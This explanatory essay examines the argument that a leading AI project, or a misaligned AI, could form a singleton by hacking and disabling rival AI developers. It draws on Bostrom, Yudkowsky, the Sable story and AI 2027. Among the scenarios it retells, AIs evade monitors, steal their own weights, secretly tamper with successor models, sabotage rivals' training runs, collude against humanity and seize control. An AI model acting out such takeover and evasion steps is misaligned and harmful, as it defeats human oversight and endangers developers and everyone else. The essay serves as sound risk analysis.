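# Cyber disabling of competing AI projects as a route to a singleton

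## What is a singleton, and how could hacking rivals create one?

A singleton, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. Writers on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence use the term for one possible outcome of very advanced AI. Some of them argue that the first such AI, or whoever controls it, could create a singleton by hacking the other developers to stop any competitor from arising.

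*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a singleton's governing agency two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. It doesn't have to run everything itself, since a singleton could contain many independent people and groups with their own aims, much as a liberal state does. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, points out that a singleton may also destroy the civilization it takes over.

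According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve coordination problems across the whole world, such as ending an arms race. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one. Some of the routes he described involve no force, since advanced cultures might converge on the same values. Hacking rivals belongs to a more forceful route he described, in which an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superior technology to keep others from catching up. He also warned that creating a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power could have its own downsides and risks.

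In a multipolar outcome, by contrast, several AI systems, companies or states keep comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be better than a singleton. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that one advanced AI in ten shares humanity's values. A single dominant AI would then have a ten percent chance of sharing them. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably fare better in that case, partly because weak parties can gain by joining coalitions. This reasoning assumes that AIs turn out well or badly independently of one another. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), observes that AIs built from the same template might all contain the same flaw, and that the existence of many competing humans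 did little to help other hominid species. He also worries that a future technology, in cyberwarfare or elsewhere, may favor attack so strongly that a multipolar world could not contain it.

### Advantage, takeoff and lead

To force a singleton on the world, an actor first needs what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other things large enough for "complete world domination". The actor might decline to use that advantage, so gaining it is a separate event from forming a singleton. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the requirement changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also take much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant party has to be safe from attack itself.

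How anyone could get so far ahead depends on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom describes it with a schematic formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort starts to come from the system itself, and after that every gain helps to produce the next. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts hours, days or weeks, slow if it lasts many years or decades, and moderate if it falls in between. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Katja Grace, in the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, set out his argument for this as a chain of ten claims and did not think it held. She thought the most controversial claim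 was that a human-level AI would either grow explosively before the crossover or already be close to it.

The lead is how far ahead the front-runner is of the next project, measured in time; Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call it lag time. The same lead can mean very different things depending on how fast AI capability grows. If capability doubles once a year, a project six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its pursuer, which is a comfortable commercial position but not much more. If capability doubles every month, a project six months ahead is 64 times as capable.

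### The argument in six steps

Written out in full, the argument from a lead to a singleton by way of hacking runs like this:

1. One project pulls ahead of all the others.
2. Its AI, or the people using that AI, can break into the other projects and do serious harm there. This has to work against every project that could catch up, and not only against the nearest.
3. The front-runner has a reason to do it that outweighs the risks.
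4. The damage lasts. The victims do not rebuild before the front-runner has moved out of their reach.
5. No one retaliates effectively. Neither the victims nor the states that host them stop the front-runner or destroy its lead.
6. The front-runner therefore stays alone at the top, and its position hardens into a singleton.

Each step can fail even if the others hold, and the following sections test them. Two projects may be about equally advanced. A leading project that could ruin its competitors may earn more by selling to their customers. The victims may have backups, or a government may respond to a cyberattack by non-cyber means.

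The six steps are not independent, though, so multiplying their separate probabilities as if they were would be a mistake. A very large lead makes the break-ins easier, gives the victims less time to recover and leaves potential retaliators with weaker means. People will therefore tend to accept or doubt most of the steps together, depending on whether they expect a fast or a slow takeoff.

Steps 1 and 3 also conflict slightly. If AI research speeds itself up, the front-runner's lead grows without any attack, and it might do well just to keep working. If the lead is not growing, the front-runner has a stronger motive to attack but less of an advantage to attack with. A defender of the argument can reply that a project two years behind will still reach the front-runner's current level, and may then have an AI that can threaten the front-runner.

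Step 6 is a bigger step than it seems. A company that had wrecked every other AI project would have no competitor in AI, but governments would still have their armies, nuclear weapons and tax offices, so the world would not yet have a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The company is supposed to close that gap through further progress that nobody else can match. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues surveyed what experts have written about advanced AI and listed what believers in a decisive advantage expect it to supply: new weapons of mass destruction, defenses against existing ones, swarms of autonomous drones, and cyberattacks that could disable an opponent's means of striking back. Disabling the rival projects would be an early move that gives the company time to develop these capabilities.

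Hacking suits an early move because it takes computers and a connection to the target, which an AI could have from the start. Most of the other items on that list take factories, materials and time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count cyberwarfare among the main ways AI agents might compete with one another.

### What an attacker would have to hit

*Frontier developers* are the companies or state projects that train AI models at or near the best in the world. "Breaking into" one is a vague phrase because these developers depend on several quite different things, some of which an intruder can reach far more easily than others.

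| Part of an AI project | What it is | How far a network intruder can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of numbers that a trained model consists of. Whoever has a copy and enough computers can run the model. | Directly, wherever a copy sits on a connected machine |
| Code | The programs that train, test and run models | Directly |
| Data | The text and other material from which models learn, and the records of past experiments | Directly |
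| Chips and data centers | Specialized processors in large numbers, and the buildings that house and cool them | Through the software that controls the equipment |
| Power | The electricity supply | Through the control systems of the site or the utility |
| Staff | The researchers and engineers | Indirectly, by shutting them out of their tools |
| Know-how | What the staff have learned about which methods work | Hardly at all, as far as it is in people's heads |

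The security chapters of *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States should protect an effort to build superintelligence, cover many of the same topics. They discuss data centers, hardware and software supply chains, energy, AI developers and their personnel. The report's summary describes frontier AI research as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, with the Chinese Communist Party as the main concern.

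The parts of an AI project differ in how easily a victim could replace them. A developer that lost every copy of its weights would have to pay for another *training run*, which takes weeks or months of computation on a great many chips. A developer with one intact copy would lose very little. Computing power is expensive, but Bostrom noted in 2017 that it is fairly widely distributed around the world and can be bought. He also noted that ideas spread partly through staff and interns moving between employers. A rival that loses its files but keeps its people and money therefore still has much of what it needs to start over, although starting over may take longer than the front-runner allows.

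*Disabling* a rival means making it unable to build or run competitive AI. An intruder could also do several things that fall short of this. The most familiar is theft, which leaves the victim with everything it had before, because the thief only copies the weights. Theft helps laggards most, since a front-runner learns little from a weaker model. It therefore matters to this argument mostly as a way for laggards to stay in the race. An intruder might instead take over a rival's computers and use them for its own work. This gives the front-runner more computing power and the victim less, but it disables the victim only if the victim cannot get the machines back or find others.

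Delay is harder to distinguish from disabling. Spoiling a training run sets a developer back by some weeks or months, after which it can try again. In a slow takeoff, that is a nuisance. In a fast one, a month might be all the front-runner needs, in which case the attack would have the same effect as permanently disabling the rival. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein avoid the problem by defining an attack in their model as any action that permanently disempowers an actor who has not mounted a defense. An ordinary cyberattack does not meet that definition.

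### Who the attacker might be

The front-runner in the six steps could be a misaligned AI acting for itself, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that, whatever such an AI is trying to achieve, other agents powerful enough to stop it are an obstacle, so the first AI of this kind, if it knows it is the first, has reason to strike as soon as it can. It has no country or shareholders to protect, but it needs computers to run on and has to get past its own developer before it can reach rival developers.

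The attacker might also be a group of people using an AI that they control. Amadori and colleagues find that the question of control divides two camps of experts who otherwise agree on a good deal. Followers of what they call the dominance doctrine expect the first developer of superintelligence to keep control of it and gain an advantage that the developer could use to stop all other AI programs by force. Followers of the extinction doctrine expect the AI to escape its makers' control. A company that attacked its competitors would face obstacles that a rogue AI might not, including laws, a government with police and soldiers, and employees who may refuse to take part or reveal the plan. An attack led by people can also become one led by a rogue AI, since they might order the attack and then find that the AI no longer obeys them.

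The third candidate is a state, whether it runs its own AI project or directs a company's. States already have intelligence services and armies, so hacking would be one tool among many. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected that a powerful state might try to acquire foreign projects by espionage, theft, bribery, threats or conquest, and might destroy a project it could not acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. States are also the easiest attackers to hold responsible and have the most to lose from retaliation. Even a state that is behind could sabotage the leader to keep somebody else's singleton from forming.

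## What did Bostrom say about stopping competing projects?

The idea that a leading AI project could stop all the others draws heavily on Chapters 5 and 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom discusses attacks on competitors in only a few sentences there. Chapter 5 is mostly about how far ahead the leader would be, and Chapter 6 is about what a superintelligent machine could do if it had no equal.

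On page 79, Bostrom says that a leader who is far enough ahead might be able to keep its secrets from leaking, or "to sabotage its competitors' efforts" to develop advanced capabilities of their own. He also gives a reason to expect small leads, since followers can copy a leader's ideas, but he doesn't think this advantage keeps growing as the gap widens. A project that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's methods well enough to copy them, just as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front.

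An AI that ran its own project might be especially good at keeping secrets, because its parts would all have the same goals, whereas a company has employees whom competitors can hire or bribe. Bostrom admits in a note that an AI might also be easy to steal, because it is software that a thief could carry away on a portable memory device.

### Leads in earlier races

To find out how long leads usually last, Bostrom collected dates for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered important for military or symbolic reasons.

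| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
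| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. The six gaps average about 26 months, but three were four months or less and three were three years or more. He acknowledges that the figures also depend on what counts as the same technology. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953 and its first "true" fusion bomb in 1955. His 36-month gap for the fusion bomb matches the later test, and using the earlier one would cut the gap to less than a year.

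These races may not tell us much about AI, because they all involved the same two countries and the laggard often had help from spies and published information. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison, because nobody has to build new factories for them. Academics discovered two central ideas of modern cryptography in 1976 and 1978, and it came out only later that cryptographers at a British government agency had known them since the early 1970s.

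A project that wants to stop all its competitors has to know who they are. On pages 84 and 85, Bostrom says that an intelligence agency could probably keep track of the leading project by watching the few projects with the most resources, but that preventing all AI work elsewhere would take far more surveillance. He wrote that AI research at the time required only a personal computer. Today's frontier developers need large data centers, which are much harder to hide.

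Competitors behind the nearest one also matter. Britain tested a fission bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, and France and China followed in 1960 and 1964. If the United States had stopped only the Soviet program, its monopoly would have lasted just three years longer. In another note, Bostrom points out that the expected gap between the first two projects shrinks, though slowly, as more projects compete. He expected only a handful of serious competitors.

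Bostrom then compares his estimates of the leads between projects with the speed of takeoff. He thinks two projects are highly unlikely to be close enough to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but several will very probably go through a slow one together. In a moderate takeoff, either could happen.

### The twelve-month example

Two projects whose takeoffs overlap may still finish far apart. On pages 82 and 83, Bostrom gives the example of a takeoff that lasts a year. An AI takes nine months to get from the human level to the crossover, when it begins to drive most of its own improvement, and three more months to become what he calls a strong superintelligence. The leading project starts six months before the next one.

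| Month | Leading project | Following project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches human level | Six months short of human level |
| 6 | Three months short of crossover | Reaches human level |
| 9 | Crossover | Six months short of crossover |
| 12 | Strong superintelligence | Three months short of crossover |
| 15 | | Crossover |
| 18 | | Strong superintelligence |

At month 12 the leader has a superintelligence, while people are still doing most of the work of improving the follower's AI. Bostrom writes that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the chance to make its control permanent "by disabling the competing projects and establishing a singleton". The last two rows of the table show what would happen if the leader didn't do this.

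The leader can finish before the follower's crossover only if its lead is longer than the time from crossover to superintelligence, which is three months here. With a two-month lead, the follower would cross over at month 11, and both projects would be growing explosively at the same time. If the leader's crossover came at month 3 instead of month 9, it would need a lead of more than nine months. Bostrom uses his figures to show that such a case is possible and doesn't argue for them. He also assumes a constant six-month gap, so the follower never catches up by copying or stealing the leader's discoveries.

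A simple model from earlier in the book helps to explain why the same lead in time can become a much larger lead in capability. It applies his formula for the speed of takeoff, optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Bostrom supposes that people contribute a constant effort *c*, that the AI contributes effort equal to its own capability *I*, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. After the crossover this gives

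d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

In Bostrom's illustration, capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, when *I* equals *c*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and just under 18 months after the crossover the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was then. If two projects follow this curve six months apart, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower when the leader reaches the crossover. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold from there, it is about 260 times as capable as the follower, which is still at less than four times the crossover level. Bostrom warns that many other curves are possible and that growth like this would slow at the latest when the AI neared the physical limits of computing.

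At the end of Chapter 6 (p. 104), Bostrom writes that one project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage in a moderate takeoff as well as in a fast one. This is stronger than saying a moderate takeoff could go "either way", and it depends mostly on growth speeding up after the crossover.

The attack on competitors has a different purpose in each of the two passages. On page 79, a leader might sabotage competitors to stay ahead. In the twelve-month example, the leader already has a superintelligence and a decisive advantage, and it disables the other projects to make that advantage permanent. The six-step argument needs the attack to work earlier, while the front-runner still needs time to develop the rest of its power. The example doesn't support that, because a project that has a superintelligence at month 12 may have nothing close to one at month 8.

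Bostrom sees a danger that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if several finish close together. On page 177 he imagines two projects that become superintelligent a few days apart. Research might then go thousands or millions of times faster than human research, so the leader could complete another breakthrough within those few days. He grants that the leader wouldn't gain a decisive advantage this way if discoveries also spread between projects that much faster, through espionage or other means.

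### Why use an advantage that the United States did not use?

On pages 87 to 90, Bostrom discusses the possibility that a project with a decisive advantage might leave its competitors alone. His example is the United States from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. He thinks the country may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have gained one. It could have built up its arsenal, threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear program, and carried out the threat if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favored launching or threatening a first strike.

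The United States tried a milder approach with the Baruch Plan of 1946. The country would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology. Members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because he could see that the other members would easily outvote him.

Bostrom calls the comparison only vaguely analogous. It is weaker still if the Americans held back partly because they couldn't have won without unacceptable losses, since their restraint would then be little evidence of what someone would do who could. The United States had few bombs at first and had to deliver them by aircraft, and the Soviet Union had just won a war despite losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in the first two years.

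Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI might be less restrained. One is that people and governments usually value each additional gain less as they get richer, so they avoid large gambles. A state wouldn't normally risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion. An AI might instead value every additional gain equally. Suppose an agent can keep the peace and end up with a tenth of the world's resources, or attack and end up with everything or nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will attack whenever its chance of winning is above 10 percent. If its satisfaction grows only with the square root of its resources, it will attack only if that chance is at least about 32 percent.

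This shows that an AI with unlimited goals would be more dangerous, but Bostrom doesn't claim that AIs must have such goals. On page 180 he says that agents that can be satisfied with limited resources would prefer a guaranteed share to a fight in which they might get nothing. Even so, an AI with modest goals might attack a competitor if it expected the competitor to attack first.

Many people also have moral limits they would not cross for any gain, and others stop once a result is good enough. Bostrom says an artificial agent need not be like this. But it could be if its developers managed to train it that way. His point therefore applies best to an AI whose training has failed, and hardly at all to a company whose managers still decide what its AI does.

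The argument about uncertainty seems weaker. Revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, which makes people hesitate before taking drastic, unprecedented action. A superintelligence might foresee the results better and so hesitate less, but only if the attack really is a good idea. It would also foresee failure better, and might notice a hidden competitor or likely retaliation that human planners would have missed.

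Conspirators also have to worry about one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the rest, thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could do it again. Anyone in the original group might end up on the losing side, and so has reason to leave the rules alone. A single unified AI wouldn't have this problem, but an AI project would probably run many copies of its AI, and they would have to stay loyal to a common goal. Bostrom says on page 179 that creating such a group requires at least a partial solution to the control problem, which is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Exact copies might share a goal at first, but copies that go on learning could drift apart. Bostrom concedes in a note that the conspirators' problem may remain if people control the AI.

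His last reason, that a takeover might do little damage, is the strongest, since it doesn't depend on how an AI thinks. Conquering the world by nuclear war would have been horrific even for the winner. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine a country so far ahead that it could easily disarm all others, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged. Such a first strike would be much more tempting, to people as well as to machines. His example concerns weapons, but sabotaging a competitor's computers is tempting for much the same reason, since it might stop the project without killing anybody.

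Later in the book he adds that digital minds would have less to fear from revenge, because they could restore themselves from backups after even a devastating counterattack. For the same reason, a competitor's AI would be hard to get rid of if copies of it existed elsewhere.

Bostrom cautiously concludes that these considerations make it more likely that a superintelligent power with a large enough advantage would use that advantage to form a singleton, but he gives no probability.

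### Where the hacking comes from

Bostrom doesn't say in Chapter 5 or Chapter 6 that the leading project would disable its competitors by hacking them. In Chapter 5 he leaves the method open. On page 94, in Chapter 6, he lists six kinds of skill that could give an AI a "superpower": strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. He says an AI with the hacking superpower could seize computing power over the internet, escape from a computer on which its makers had confined it, steal money, and hijack infrastructure or military robots. He doesn't include attacking other AI projects among these uses. Neither does *Superintelligence 8*, a post in the online reading guide to the book, which sums up the uses of hacking as stealing hardware, money and infrastructure and escaping human control.

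The takeover scenario on pages 95 to 97 doesn't need an attack on competitors, because Bostrom sets it in a world where the superintelligence "has as yet no peers". The AI improves itself, makes its plans and conceals them. At this stage, hacking might help it escape confinement or take control of automated laboratories. Once it no longer needs secrecy, it might begin with a "strike" that eliminates humanity and any automatic systems capable of intelligent opposition. A rival AI would be such a system, so this is the closest the chapter comes to describing how an AI might disable a competitor. Bostrom's main example of a strike uses an advanced weapon that the AI has invented and secretly put in place. He also mentions hacking into human weapons, but thinks this might be unnecessarily slow.

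The cyber version of the argument combines the disabling of competing projects from Chapter 5 with the hacking from Chapter 6. The combination is natural, since a competitor's data center is infrastructure, and an AI that seized computing power over the internet could well seize a competitor's. But Bostrom gives no argument that hacking would be enough to stop a rival project, so people who hold the cyber version have to supply one. Showing that hacking wouldn't be enough would not refute Bostrom, because his superintelligence could use other means.

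Bostrom doesn't seem to have thought hacking mattered much. On page 99 he notes that an AI could quickly take over drones, automated factories and other connected equipment, though better cybersecurity might make this harder. He then doubts that this matters in the end, because one human helper would probably be enough for a superintelligence to complete its preparations.

Bostrom defines "superpower" relative to other agents, which matters when the target is another AI project. For technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence, an AI has the superpower only if it is substantially better than the rest of civilization combined. *Superintelligence 8* applies this standard to all six skills. Bostrom's standard for hacking is less definite and requires a high level of skill compared with other agents, such as computer security experts. A competitor's AI would be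 one of those agents, so a leader might be far better than any human defender and still have only a small advantage over an AI six months behind it.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, also raises a more general objection to Chapter 6. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect, so intelligence doesn't always bring power in proportion. A superintelligence might be smarter than humans as an elephant is smarter than a mouse, without having enormous power over them. Hacking perhaps best supports Bostrom's argument, since someone clever enough to find a flaw in a program can often exploit it without building anything first.

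### Yudkowsky's first mover

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, suggested before Bostrom that one AI might stop another. He described a "first-mover effect" in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). In the draft, Yudkowsky (2007) defined it as a situation in which the future of life from Earth depends mainly on the character of the first mind to pass some key threshold of intelligence. That AI could wipe out humanity if it was hostile, or prevent hostile AIs from arising or doing harm if it was friendly.

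Bostrom gave three examples, each with a different threshold. In the first, an AI that begins to improve itself becomes superintelligent within weeks, before any other project does. In the second, two AIs are almost level, but one develops molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, a few hours before the other. It may then be able to disable the other's research before that research succeeds. In the third, an AI takes over the internet and keeps other AIs out of it, then holds back other projects through economic dominance, covert action, blackmail or manipulation.

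The second example describes disabling a rival's research six years before Bostrom's book, although with nanotechnology. The third is closer to the cyber version, since it starts with control of a computer network. But Yudkowsky treats the internet mainly as a resource that only one AI can have, and the methods he lists for stopping other projects afterward work on people and organizations at least as much as on machines. None of the examples involves a lead of months. The second has a lead of hours, which matters only because the last step is so powerful and quick.

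Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, later compared humans, as the first intelligences, with the first molecule that could copy itself. That molecule was unsophisticated but historically important because it came first. They thought the first self-improving AIs might have a similarly large impact for similar reasons. The comparison is a good reason to care about the first AI's values, but it gives less support for an attack, because the molecule simply multiplied. Yudkowsky and colleagues also thought progress could be sudden because software was the bottleneck, so by the time someone wrote a powerful AI, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. Frontier developers now spend heavily on specialized chips to train each model, which makes sudden progress of this kind less likely than it seemed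 in 2010.

### Bostrom's later view of leads

In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom argued that publishing algorithms and code could be dangerous because developers would then differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them would stay close to the front. Suppose that making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a large lead can stop and do that work, but in a close race, stopping would let someone less careful take the lead. The same problem arises with a safety measure that makes the AI run a hundred times slower.

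A leader that was far enough ahead could accept a slower AI for a while and use the time to organize the world so that nobody else could launch a faster but worse one. Bostrom mentions forming a singleton as one way to do this. This gives even a well-intentioned leader a motive to stop its competitors, and the motive is stronger the more dangerous it believes their AIs to be. He doesn't say how the leader would stop them, and he refers to global coordination, which could mean a treaty. He mentions cyberattacks in the paper, but not as a way for a leader to stop its competitors.

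A note in the paper also helps explain why secrecy might produce larger leads. Suppose that building an advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and that a researcher working alone has probability *p* of finding each one within a given time. The researcher's chance of finding them all is *p*^*k*. A group has a higher probability *q* for each idea, so its chance is *q*^*k*. If *p* is 10 percent, *q* is about 65 percent for a group of ten equally good researchers. If the AI takes three ideas, the lone researcher has a 0.1 percent chance of success and the group has about a 28 percent chance, so the group is ten times as large but about 276 times as likely to succeed. But if everybody publishes, a small team may need to add only the last idea, and its chances are then roughly proportional to its size.

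Bostrom calls this model too simple to be realistic. In a world where computing power is the main constraint, it may matter little who has the ideas. He concludes that openness would make a singleton less likely, which he thinks might be catastrophic.

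## How do later scenarios describe an AI attacking other AI projects?

Bostrom didn't describe how a leading project would disable its competitors. Later writers have, some in fiction and others in arguments about what AI developers might or ought to do. Their attackers include an escaped AI, the United States government, a well-meaning developer and a company executive planning a coup. Most of them hack something, but none comes to rule the world just by hacking the other AI projects.

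### Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the most detailed story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable and tests it overnight on 200,000 GPUs. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable's thinking changes so much during the test that Galvanic's monitoring systems stop recognizing dangerous thoughts. Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies on their networks begin to work together. They steal the eight-terabyte file of Sable's weights and get a copy running on 2,000 GPUs that nobody monitors.

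Sable has good reason to worry about competitors. Its secret copy has a hundredth of the computing power that Galvanic used for one overnight test. It also can't make itself much smarter, because ordinary training would change its goals and it doesn't yet understand its own workings well enough to redesign them by hand. Meanwhile, other companies can keep training better models.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable first breaks into Galvanic itself. The company is preparing a smaller model, Sable-mini, and copies of Sable overwrite the finished weights with weights that Sable prefers (p. 136). The passage also appears in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version of the story. Galvanic releases the altered model to the public, which lets Sable study and influence everyone who uses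 it. This may be the most successful cyberattack in the book because it doesn't destroy anything, so Galvanic doesn't notice it. A company that lost its weights would notice at once and start to rebuild.

About five months after that release, Sable turns on rival companies. SuperSummary lists four methods:

- It corrupts their training runs.
- It creates scandals.
- It drives wedges between researchers and the companies they work for.
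- It introduces subtle flaws into chips during manufacturing.

Of the four methods, only corrupting training runs is clearly a cyberattack on an AI project. The scandals and quarrels target people, which compensates for how little hacking can affect what researchers know. All four methods can also pass for bad luck. A company whose training run goes badly will probably suspect its own engineers first. But Sable's caution limits what it can achieve, because an attack can't do too much damage at once and still look like bad luck.

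Sable also can't reach some military AI labs, because their networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or other outside networks. Even if Sable delayed every company in the world, it could still face competition from a single such lab. Sabotage therefore gives Sable more time but doesn't make it the only advanced AI.

Sable next looks for a way to weaken humanity without wrecking the power stations and data centers it still needs. It builds a version of itself that specializes in biomedicine and follows orders, and uses it to design a virus. The infection seems mild at first, but about a month later it causes up to twelve kinds of cancer. Sable-mini can design a cure for each patient with an hour of computation, so governments and companies devote every GPU in the world to running it. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, including a disproportionate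 number of AI researchers, many of whom were at a conference in San Francisco when the virus began to spread.

The pandemic weakens the rival projects in ways the sabotage couldn't. It takes away their chips and some of their best staff, and it leaves the survivors dependent on Sable's own model. Sable becomes a superintelligence only three years after it emerged from Galvanic's laboratory, when it understands its own thinking and can improve itself without changing its goals.

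This order of events matters because the six-step argument requires an early attack. Unlike the leader in Bostrom's twelve-month example, Sable attacks its competitors years before it is superintelligent, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's story the attack does not succeed.

In a coda to the story, though, they say that Sable's strategies and Galvanic's safety measures are illustrations, and that their only real prediction is that humanity would lose. They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Nobody can predict its moves, but "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call". So showing that Sable's tricks wouldn't work would not refute the book, and the story is not evidence that they would work.

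The Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* isn't strong evidence that hacking rival projects would be insufficient. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they were trying to depict "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Galvanic, the company that develops Sable, could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone straight from the overnight test to superintelligence. Sable then wouldn't have spent months worrying about its rivals, and the book wouldn't have needed to explain how it slowed them down.

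AI in Context also made the video's version of Sable more like current models, to show that a dangerous situation might not require any major breakthrough in how AI works. This Sable reasons in text instead of raw numbers, runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and adjusts its own weights directly. Corrupting a competitor's training run doesn't seem to require the abilities removed from the story.

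### AI 2027

In AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the attackers are people, at least at first. The fictional American company OpenBrain leads the AI race, and China has gathered most of its AI effort around another company, DeepCent. By February 2027, OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that is only a little worse at hacking than the best humans, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies of it at once. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, and the US president retaliates by authorizing cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent.

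The attacks "fail to do serious, immediate damage". China has already moved 40 percent of its AI computing power into a central development zone, cut that zone off from outside networks and divided it internally, so an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. An air gap stops these attacks, as it does Sable's. But the Americans' aim, to punish and delay a rival, is more modest than Sable's.

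AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, published alongside the story, estimates a larger long-term effect, with American sabotage slowing the Chinese project by 40 percent by December 2027 despite the air gap. The percentage is the share of growth in AI's research speedup that the attacker prevents. If Chinese AI would otherwise have gone from a tenfold speedup to a twentyfold one, a 40 percent slowdown would leave it at sixteenfold.

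Most of the difference between February and December comes from better hackers. The group measures hacking skill by a "hacking horizon", the length of task an AI can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a team of five top professionals. In a poll, respondents thought slowing a rival by about a third would take a horizon 10 to 50 times as long as the rival's. OpenBrain has an advantage of that size by the end of 2027. Attackers also want to stay hidden in the early months, because an undiscovered bug can disrupt a project for weeks or months. They care less about secrecy later, when relations are already bad.

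These figures are rough estimates about fictional projects, but a group that expected AI to become superhuman at hacking within two years thought that an all-out national effort would leave the nearest competitor still working, though more slowly. It thought China would withstand the attack only because of its extreme isolation, and expected defenders to have the advantage by 2028 as both sides' AIs found and fixed more security flaws.

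Even without an attack, the threat of sabotage also reduces the computing power available to China's central project. In August 2027, China leaves out chips at sites without good security. It can't easily spare them, because it has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's fifth.

In October, some of OpenBrain's researchers want to stop using its newest model because they think it may be working against the company. Less worried researchers and executives reply that slowing down would give up the American lead, unless the government could negotiate a last-minute treaty or sabotage the Chinese project. Both options seem extreme and unlikely, and sabotage would probably take physical attacks ("kinetic strikes"). The government has an easier way to deal with OpenBrain's American competitors, which are about six months behind, and it requires no hacking.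 It has drawn up a plan to take over their data centers under the Defense Production Act, an American law on industrial production for national defense, and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

By this time, OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, is a far better hacker than any human, and its goals differ from those of its makers. It runs the company's cybersecurity, but it doesn't attack other projects or even try to escape. As long as it seems obedient, OpenBrain will let it design the next model, Agent-5, which it secretly makes loyal to Agent-4. Breaking into DeepCent on its own initiative would risk revealing its disloyalty.

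A surviving competitor is also useful to the AI. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's leaders refuse to stop using Agent-4 largely because DeepCent is only two months behind. In 2028, Agent-5 gets permission to build robots and factories on a vast scale by persuading the American military that China is building terrifying weapons. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. If Agent-5 had destroyed the Chinese project in 2027, it would have lost its best argument for more power.

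DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, eventually sees that Agent-5 is doing what it would do in Agent-5's place, and the two AIs agree to support each other against humanity. In 2029 they propose to end the arms race by replacing themselves with a new AI, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries but actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and it "has no rival". A year later it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

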